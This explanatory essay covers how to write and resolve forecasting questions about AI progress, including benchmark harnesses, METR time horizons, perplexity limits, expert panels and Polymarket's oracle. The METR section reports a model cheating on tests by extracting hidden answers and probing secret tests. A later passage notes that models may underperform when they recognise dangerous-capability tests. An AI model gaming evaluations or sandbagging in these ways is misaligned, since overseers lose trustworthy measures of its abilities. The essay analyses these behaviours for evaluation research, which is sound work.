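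### Two scores on one day

On 3 September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. The scores differed because the model was run with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

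Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended more on the harness than on the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, far above its best score under the Standard harness. A question about whether any model would reach 90% on the benchmark by the end of September would therefore have had two defensible answers.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it explained that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing those two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument that a test should use the same settings as its products is reasonable.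 ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, and that a future AGI should be able to cope with them.

For a safety threshold, the higher score seems more relevant, since an attacker would use whichever settings work best. Measuring progress requires using the same harness throughout. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored under the Standard harness. Under that same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very fast.

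A percentage on ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model makes with a human baseline, so it isn't the share of games solved. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public set. "Human-level on ARC-AGI-3" could therefore mean 48% or 100%.

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, which published a corrected edition in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. A question about the old edition may have set a threshold that no model could reach. If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong, for example, a model that solves every problem will score only 80%. The corrected edition has 43 problems in its hardest tier, Tier 4. OpenAI claims that Astra scores 98% on that tier, but 42 correct answers out of 43 is 97.7%, so whether Astra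 meets a threshold of exactly 98% might depend on whether the resolver rounds. That score also leaves almost no room to distinguish Astra from any later model.

### How to score a cheat

METR measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

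Here t is the time a person needs, β describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "50% time horizon", the value of t at which the formula gives a success rate of one half. The estimate is reliable only if the set includes enough tasks that the model fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

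When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests were.

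| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None published |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model didn't do the task, but it underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with a different skill. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. All three figures also depend on how much cheating METR detected, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

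METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The time horizon was supposed to inform that decision, but METR had to rely on judgement instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below even the High threshold in that category.

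The uncertainty can be large even without cheating. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice the previous leader's, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that, given this uncertainty, the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. Lee also notes that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas people at work often have to decide what needs doing and may disagree about whether it was done well.

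METR has since tried to cover more of that kind of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its new results in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. A model that codes for days without help may still be poor at choosing what to research, and meeting a threshold about automating research takes both skills. Because the tasks have changed, anyone writing a question about time horizons also has to specify which set of tasks it refers to.

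### Training loss as a limit

OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, would base them on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a model assigns, before each token, to every token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on for n tokens, then:

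log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A log-perplexity of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1.

Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as the loss fell. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives his figures, which were measured on internal OpenAI code that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could usefully reason in steps. Models below 0.8 showed what OpenAI calls transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and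 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be, and he concedes that it was not obvious in advance that the earlier ones would appear where they did. This uncertainty supports a limit, since developers would have to stop before they reached abilities nobody had thought to test for. It also weakens the case for one, because nobody can say which danger lies at which value.

He lists four weaknesses himself, which Mint's *Explained* quotes at length.

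Laboratories use different test sets, training data and tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 nats per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 200 nats, so they predict the file equally well, but the first appears better because its average is lower. Dividing the total by the file's length and converting to bits gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte.

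In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested bits per byte for this reason. Suleyman also published a score of 0.819 for a model he calls MAI-2 Base, apparently the MAI-Base-2 that Exame describes. Microsoft uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set, so the score can be compared directly with OpenAI's figures. It puts the model near GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Another company can therefore make the measurement, but this falls well short of an independent check because Microsoft is an OpenAI shareholder and reported its own result.

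Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. A model might predict code very well because it has learned a company's formatting habits. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

The third weakness, and the most serious for a safety limit, is that perplexity doesn't capture gains made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes models far more capable without reducing their loss. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model is much more capable. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

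Finally, no model can reach a loss of zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. If that value is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the removable loss. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes only 13%. A limit of 0.70 might therefore be close to the best that pretraining can achieve or far from it.

Other researchers supported the proposal with reservations. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on. A METR colleague of hers, speaking personally, was unsure it was the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubted this but noted that OpenAI acknowledges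 the test set is small.

The proposal also keeps a vague term, so outsiders might be able to tell when a company had to stop but not when it could start again. Developers would stop at the number and could continue once their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

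### When developers are judged by the number

All these measures were more informative before anything depended on them. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Once people have a reason to hit a target, it stops being a good measure. A developer that wants high benchmark scores for advertising can train on similar problems to get them, but the same developer may want a low score to stay under a safety threshold.

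A company could stay under the threshold in a different way for each measure. Under a compute limit, it could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Under a perplexity limit, it could train on less code, so that the model does worse on a test made of code without becoming much less capable overall, or it could put its effort into reinforcement learning rather than improving pretraining. If a law used time horizons, even METR's sensible rule on cheating would give a company close to the threshold less reason to train its model not to cheat, because detected cheating lowers the score.

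The model's own behaviour can also distort the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. A model that does worse when it recognises a test of dangerous skills could therefore stay below a threshold without anyone at the company intending it.

Keeping the test secret makes it harder to train for, but stops outsiders from checking the score. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let approved reviewers see sensitive material in private. If even private review is too dangerous, they would not let a paper use the result to claim that a model is below a threshold. For everything else, they ask authors to publish the test questions, the code, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model, so other people can repeat the test.

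A score also needs a stated link to the rule it is supposed to test. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it looked for signs that the model would dramatically accelerate AI research, which is close to the wording of Anthropic's threshold. But METR warned that the work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold", which rules out using the result to judge compliance with Anthropic's policy.

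A question about ARC-AGI-3 that avoids the confusion over Astra's two scores might read:

> Will ARC Prize report in 2027 that an AI model has scored at least 90.0% on the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-3? ARC Prize must run the test itself, using the games, the Standard harness (not the Provider Adapter harness) and the scoring formula that it used for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model may use any reasoning setting, but the whole test must cost no more than $50,000. A game scores zero if ARC Prize finds that the model exploited a fault in the test while playing it. The resolver uses the first score that ARC Prize publishes for each model, to one decimal place, unless ARC Prize corrects it by 31 January 2028. If ARC Prize stops using this version of the test before any model qualifies, the question is void.

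The cost limit is meant to exclude models that reach 90% only at a price nobody would pay, but it should be set carefully. Under the Standard harness, Astra's test cost about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting and between $37,000 and $50,000 at every other setting, so a $30,000 limit would have excluded all but one of its runs.

Anyone could settle this question from ARC Prize's website, but a "yes" would not show that the model was dangerous. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A regulator could reasonably use a score of 90% to decide which models to examine more closely, but would need other evidence to decide whether one had crossed a threshold for hacking or biological weapons.

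## Expert panels as judges

When no number tracks a danger closely enough, a question writer can keep the vague word and name a panel of experts to decide whether it applies. The panel can deal with ambiguity, vagueness and cases the writer left out. It can't see a company's private evidence unless the company shares it, and then everyone else has to trust the panel's verdict.

### What the rule has to fix in advance

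Suppose a question depends on whether a network that an AI model broke into was a "hardened target", as in the second condition of OpenAI's Critical level. A clause that hands this decision to a panel might read:

> Five security researchers decide whether the network was hardened. The question writer names them and three reserves before the question opens. None may work for, advise or own shares in an AI developer. Each answers the question "Would an experienced team without AI have needed more than a month to break in?" All five see the same documents and vote in writing, with reasons, before seeing each other's votes. The answer is yes if at least three vote yes, and otherwise no. If fewer than five of the eight can serve, the question is void.

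Naming the members early stops the question's writer from choosing judges after seeing which answer looks likely. The panel needs reserves because some members will lose interest or join an AI company. The field is small, so the ban on ties to developers also excludes many of the people who know the most.

If the panel only had to decide whether the network was hardened, five experts might apply five definitions. The question about a month's work reduces that variation, but it differs slightly from OpenAI's condition. That difference may be acceptable if forecasters can read the panel's question before they answer.

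For a five-member panel, requiring "at least three" yes votes is safer than requiring "a majority", because members may abstain. If two vote yes, one votes no and two say they can't tell, yes has a majority of the votes cast but not of the panel.

### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

Recruiting a panel for every question is slow, so Parallel, which made the forecasting dictionary, also set up a standing panel called the AI Forecasting Resolution Council. Terraform and Goldhaber introduced it in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, alongside the dictionary and a database of 76 questions about AI progress. The members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI. Any forecasting project could request a verdict from them by submitting a form with a short title, the platform that would use the verdict and a contact person. Parallel promised to say within a week whether the council could take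 the request. If too many requests came in, Parallel would choose among them.

Parallel wanted the council mainly for questions that no news archive could settle, including questions about what would have happened under different circumstances. Suppose someone forecast in 2000 that, by 2020, a program that learned only by playing against itself would play the board game Othello better than any human. The necessary methods very probably existed by 2020, but nobody had bothered to build the program, so the forecast was strictly wrong. The council could instead judge whether someone with specified resources could have built it with 2020 technology. Many safety thresholds raise the same problem because they concern what a model could do if somebody tried.

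The council would also compare results across benchmarks when researchers switched between them, and decide what counted as "hard-coded" knowledge. It could also rate how plausible a research programme seemed. For such ratings, Parallel wanted judges whose opinions were harder to predict than the events they were judging, so that forecasters would study the events rather than the judges.

Panels can also estimate quantities. *Long list of AI questions*, a forum version of the list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes a question on how much less computing power it will take to match the best results of April 2023 on a large set of benchmarks. For each benchmark, the answer is log₂(C₁/C₂), where C₁ is the compute needed in 2023 and C₂ is the compute needed later, so a fall from 800 units to 100 counts as three halvings. Someone has to estimate both amounts for every benchmark, so the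 question resolves as a council's best estimate of the average across benchmarks. If five members estimate 2, 2, 3, 3 and 9 halvings, the mean is 3.8 and the median is 3, so the resolution rule should state which one to use.

That question has deadlines as late as 2035, and a council of volunteers may not last that long. Parallel's dictionary seems to have stalled soon after its launch. Parallel planned to draw voters at random from the council's members for each verdict. This makes it easy to replace people who leave, but the verdict can depend on who is drawn.

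### How much a majority helps

Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942

If each judge independently has an 80% chance of being right, a panel of five that decides by majority vote is right 94% of the time, and a panel of nine is right 98% of the time. But a majority vote is less reliable than a single judge when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If most experts misread a clause, so that each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a panel of five is right 32% of the time.

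Panel members rarely make independent mistakes, because they read the same documents and often trained in the same field. Suppose that five judges are each right 80% of the time overall, but in 15% of cases they are all wrong because the company's file omits a failed test. In the other 85%, their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 85% of the time, compared with about 94% if all their mistakes were independent. The shared errors remove about two thirds of the gain from having five judges instead of one, and adding more judges who read the same file could not raise the figure above 85%. Members with different sources of evidence would help more than a larger panel.

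A second problem is that a panel may not match the majority view of the profession it represents. If 55% of all experts would say yes, most members of a random panel of 25 will say yes only about 69% of the time. The table gives the chance of a yes verdict for different voting rules and different shares of experts who would say yes.

| Share of all experts who would vote yes | Panel of 25, at least 13 yes votes | Panel of 25, at least 17 yes votes | Panel of 101, at least 51 yes votes |
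|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 31% | 2% | 16% |
| 55% | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| 70% | 98% | 68% | Over 99% |

Requiring 17 votes for a yes, roughly two thirds of the panel, means the panel will almost never answer yes when most experts would say no. It also means the panel will answer no about a third of the time when 70% of experts would say yes. This threshold might suit a question that triggers an expensive obligation, but a question meant to give early warning should probably use a simple majority.

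### Whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists

The most ambitious question of this kind comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen, if it does (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

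The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of panellists will agree before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These years apply only if a majority does agree, so someone who held both median expert views would give only about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of a majority by 2050.

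Combining a definition with a vote is sensible, since nobody is likely to test a system against top professionals in every office job. But a strict panellist could withhold agreement because of one obscure occupation, while another might overlook it. The definition also varies within the institute's post. A footnote describes the AGI date as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is stricter than the definition because it uses the best human instead of the 90th percentile, but looser because it covers "the vast majority" of tasks instead of "every" occupation. The footnote may just be shorthand, but panellists who remembered it could vote differently.

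The post also does not make clear whether "more than 50% of LEAP panelists" means more than half of the whole panel or more than half of those who answer. People skip surveys, so the difference could decide a close vote. The timing also depends on when the institute asks the panelists. If it asked every January, a system that qualified in February might not count until the following January.

The largest uncertainty is who will be voting, because few of today's panellists will still be on the panel in the 2090s and whoever runs the survey will choose their replacements. A panel with more economists and fewer AI scientists might reach a different verdict on the same system. Anyone forecasting this question for 2090 therefore has to guess whom the institute will recruit as well as how the technology will develop.

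### Forecasting the panel or forecasting the world

Critics object that a question like this measures beliefs about the panel instead of beliefs about AI. The dispute began with another LEAP question, which gave respondents three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario. But it had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose that scenario at the end of 2030.

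titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the difference. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. The expert thinks that most of the panel would pick "rapid" with 90% probability if that were true, and with 20% probability if it weren't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

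The expert's honest forecast of the verdict is therefore 13 percentage points above the expert's belief about AI. An unbiased panel can also cause a gap if it makes mistakes. If the expert thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the forecast is 28%. At high probabilities, the same error rate lowers forecasts. Someone who sees an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will vote that AGI has been achieved, and expects that error rate, must believe there is an 87.5% chance that the definition will be met.

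When a question asks what percentage of panellists will choose an answer, the best forecast depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is about 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% otherwise. Under a rule based on squared error, which LEAP used, the expert's best answer is the probability-weighted average, about 36%, but under one based on absolute error it is 20%, the more likely outcome. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, made the related point that respondents can't express their confidence. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will pick the slow scenario would write 30%, and so would someone who is 99% sure.

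Probably few respondents worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. The institute has corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The AGI question avoids the problem with percentages because it asks for the probability of a majority, but the panel's verdict may still not match what actually happened.

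The institute's team had reasonable replies. They wanted to score the forecasts, and a count of votes gives a definite answer even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the team, also argued that asking forecasters to predict the panel's choices separates their own views from those of other experts. He imagined Bob, a stubborn panellist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens. Bob can still usefully predict what his colleagues will choose, and the institute can reward him if he is right. One reader added that people sometimes answer more honestly about others than about themselves.

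A single forecast of the panel's verdict mixes the forecaster's view of AI with their view of the panel. As titotal pointed out, someone might give a "rapid" verdict a 50% chance because progress really could go either way, or because they expect the panel to answer at random. The proposed remedy is to ask respondents first for their own probabilities for the scenarios, which nobody can score. They would then predict the panel's most common answer, and perhaps what share of the panel would agree with them if they turned out to be right. Asking both questions lengthens an already long survey, but dropping the first would leave out what most readers want to know.

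How much the objection matters depends on how likely the panel is to err. If the expert in the example thought the panel had only a 2% chance of error in each direction, a belief of 23% would produce a forecast of 24%. For a clear event that experts can observe, forecasting the panel's answer is nearly the same as forecasting the event. The two forecasts differ more when a question uses terms such as "rapid progress" and "AGI", which are the main reason for having a panel.

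### Agreeing on a definition with opponents

People who already disagree about a danger may find it particularly hard to agree on what would count as evidence of it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project by the same institute in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The median pair's estimates differed by 22.7 percentage points.

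The organisers first wanted a definition close to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential as well as extinction. After interviewing experts and exchanging drafts, they could not find satisfactory criteria for lost potential or for an "unrecoverable dystopia", so they settled on extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Advisers worried about AI thought this covered enough of the risk, and the forecasts later suggested that it captured much of what the worried participants feared.

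The compromise left out a world in which people survive but AI systems permanently hold power. Two participants could agree about extinction and differ greatly about that outcome, and the forecasts would not show it. After the results came out, one reader suggested counting AI systems as in control when they could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The reader added that the systems must either not have been intended as successors or have turned out importantly misaligned, meaning that whoever appointed them would regret it. This fills the gap in the definition, but a future panel would have to answer two questions about things that may never happen: what the systems could do, and what the people who appointed them would think in hindsight.

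Once the participants had agreed on a definition, they could measure how much an earlier event would change their minds. Both groups cared about tests of dangerous abilities, and one of the strongest questions depended on METR's evaluations. But they expected one of the best questions resolving by 2030 to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap, or 5%. These forecasts were about a distant catastrophe, and experts judging a present-day model may converge faster. Still, if panel members start this far apart, the panel's verdict may depend more on who is chosen than on the evidence. One way to limit this problem is to let each side choose two members and have those four choose a fifth.

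### The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed

A great deal of money once depended on whether an expert panel would agree that OpenAI had built AGI. Under OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft would have lost commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a press report that a 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test is easier to check than the charter's definition, but a company could meet it with very profitable software that is bad at most jobs.

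On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration by the company that it had achieved AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 in either case. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want sceptical judges.

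OpenAI didn't announce who would choose the panel, how many members it would have, what evidence they would see or how they would vote. The contract may have covered all of this. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but outsiders couldn't read either. The announcement of the panel mentioned only declarations by OpenAI, so the panel apparently couldn't start a review without one.

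The panel almost certainly no longer exists. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention the panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods, so there is a small chance that the panel survived in connection with those rights. But Willison concluded that the AGI clause had ended, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that no independent panel remained and that OpenAI had no formal duty to announce AGI.

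OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported that reading at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a journalist at the same briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

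As late as March 2026, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and might have cost Microsoft money. By September, OpenAI could talk about AGI without having to prove anything. Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had both claimed that AGI had arrived, but a week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

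Suppose a forecaster had asked in November 2025 whether the panel would verify AGI by the end of 2030. The question would have been left without a judge within six months, even though its wording seems careful because it names a judge and a date and avoids defining AGI. A "no" in 2030 would show only that two companies had renegotiated a contract. The forecaster could have named a majority of LEAP panellists as the substitute judge, but LEAP has its own definition of AGI and the contract's definition was secret, so nobody could have known whether the substitute was answering the same question.

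## External adjudicators

Several institutions already rule on whether an event has happened or how good a company's safety rules are, so a question writer doesn't have to assemble a panel. These institutions differ in what evidence they see, who pays them and whether anyone can overturn their rulings. The main difficulty for questions about AI companies is that the institutions that reliably reach a verdict see only public evidence, while those with access to private evidence often give no verdict or don't publish it.

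### Polymarket's optimistic oracle

Each Polymarket contract is a program on a blockchain that pays the winners automatically, so someone has to tell it who won. Programmers call a system that does this an oracle. Polymarket uses automatic price feeds for bets on short-term price movements. For its other markets it uses an oracle from a separate project called UMA. That oracle is "optimistic" because it accepts any proposed answer unless somebody objects. Polymarket's documentation describes four steps:

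- Proposal: anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. A wrong or premature proposal costs the proposer the whole bond, while a correct one earns a reward.
- Challenge: for two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer becomes final.
- Second round: after a dispute, someone makes a new proposal, which others can also challenge.
- Vote: if someone disputes the second proposal too, the owners of UMA's digital token debate the evidence for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter holds.

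An undisputed answer takes about two hours, and a disputed one takes four to six days. Polymarket told the Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote, according to Mint's reprint of the newspaper's investigation, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*.

The bond discourages frivolous disputes in small markets but not in large ones. Suppose a trader holds "no" shares that would pay $100,000 if the market resolved to "no". If disputing a "yes" has a 1% chance of changing the answer, the dispute is worth $1,000 on average, which is more than the bond at risk.

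The system also needs someone watching during the two hours. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* discusses a baseball market that resolved wrongly, and cautions that the design assumes somebody is available to dispute an incorrect proposal. That assumption is safe for a presidential election but less so for a small market on a clause in an AI company's safety framework, where few traders would notice that a proposer had used the wrong edition.

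### Whether Zelenskyy wore a suit

In July 2025, UMA's voters had to decide whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* (2025), the market would resolve yes if he was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he attended a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that appeared to be made of the same fabric, though their shape was less traditional than Western tailoring. The BBC called the outfit a black suit.

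The first answer to whether Zelenskyy had worn a suit, on 1 July, was yes. Traders disputed it, and after nine days the final answer was no, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The voters had a precedent from May, when UMA ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit. Traders on the losing side pointed to the many news outlets that had used the word "suit".

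A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one. Neither better evidence nor more honest voters could have removed this ambiguity. The market's creator could have removed it by adding a sentence to the rules, for example that the answer was yes if at least two of three named news agencies called the outfit a suit.

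Traders exchanged about $242 million in this market, more than 57% of it (about $138 million) in the six days after the market should have closed. Traders had already seen the photographs by then, so most of this later trading was a bet on how the token holders would vote and added no information about what Zelenskyy wore.

Critics alleged that large token holders had bought the verdict. They noted that all of UMA's tokens were worth about $95 million, less than half the amount traded. This comparison exaggerates the incentive, because trading volume counts the same share each time it changes hands, while a false verdict pays only on the shares still outstanding. It also exaggerates the cost of an attack, because an attacker would need only a majority of the tokens used to vote. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation, and UMA's co-founder denied it.

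### Voters with a stake

The Wall Street Journal's May 2026 investigation gives better grounds for concern. It linked at least 60% of UMA's active voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had bet on the answer in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets accounted for more than half of the votes. These findings don't prove that the rulings were wrong, but betting on a case is a conflict of interest that would disqualify a judge.

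One voter, known as Scout, defended the practice to the newspaper. He argued that people without a stake spend at most five minutes on a dispute, whereas he had a financial reason to find the best answer. He has a point about effort, since long rules take time to read and disinterested voters earn little for reading them. But his stake rewards him for finding arguments for the answer he has bet on, whether or not it is right.

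UMA also fines voters in the minority, to push them towards the correct answer. This works when the correct answer is obvious, because each voter expects the others to choose it. In an unclear case, the fine rewards guessing how others will vote. Someone who thinks the outfit was a suit, but expects 70% of the tokens to go to "no", does better by voting no. The debate before the vote is public, and some traders treat the votes of UMA.rocks, a service that pools its members' tokens, as a sign of how the rest will go.

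There is little chance of appeal after a vote. Mint reports that Polymarket has rarely overruled UMA. Polymarket can issue clarifications beforehand, which voters should consider, but under its rules these "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". That limit leaves much room for argument, as when Polymarket decided, after Anthropic had launched Fable 5, to count any "Mythos-class" model.

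A question is hard to settle when an event happens before the deadline but is disclosed after it, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. Strategy, which holds a large stock of bitcoin, sold 32 coins between 26 and 31 May but did not report the sale until 1 June. A Polymarket market had asked whether it would sell any "by May 31". According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), Polymarket took the view that nothing had confirmed the sale within the period. The voters deciding the dispute could choose no, yes or "too early". During the vote, "yes" shares fell below one cent, so traders expected "yes" to lose even though the sale had happened. A market on Anthropic's summer training pause could have failed in the same way, because the company disclosed the pause weeks after it began.

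Polymarket had more disputes by May 2026 than in all of 2025. In June, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled because it was unclear whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, 2026). A lawsuit covered in Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) alleges that the resolution process is open to manipulation. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that Polymarket's new contracts will be able to take answers from UMA, Chainlink or other sources, with new markets tentatively due to start on 2 November. Anyone who plans to rely on a Polymarket ruling should therefore check which oracle will make it.

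### Platforms that resolve their own questions

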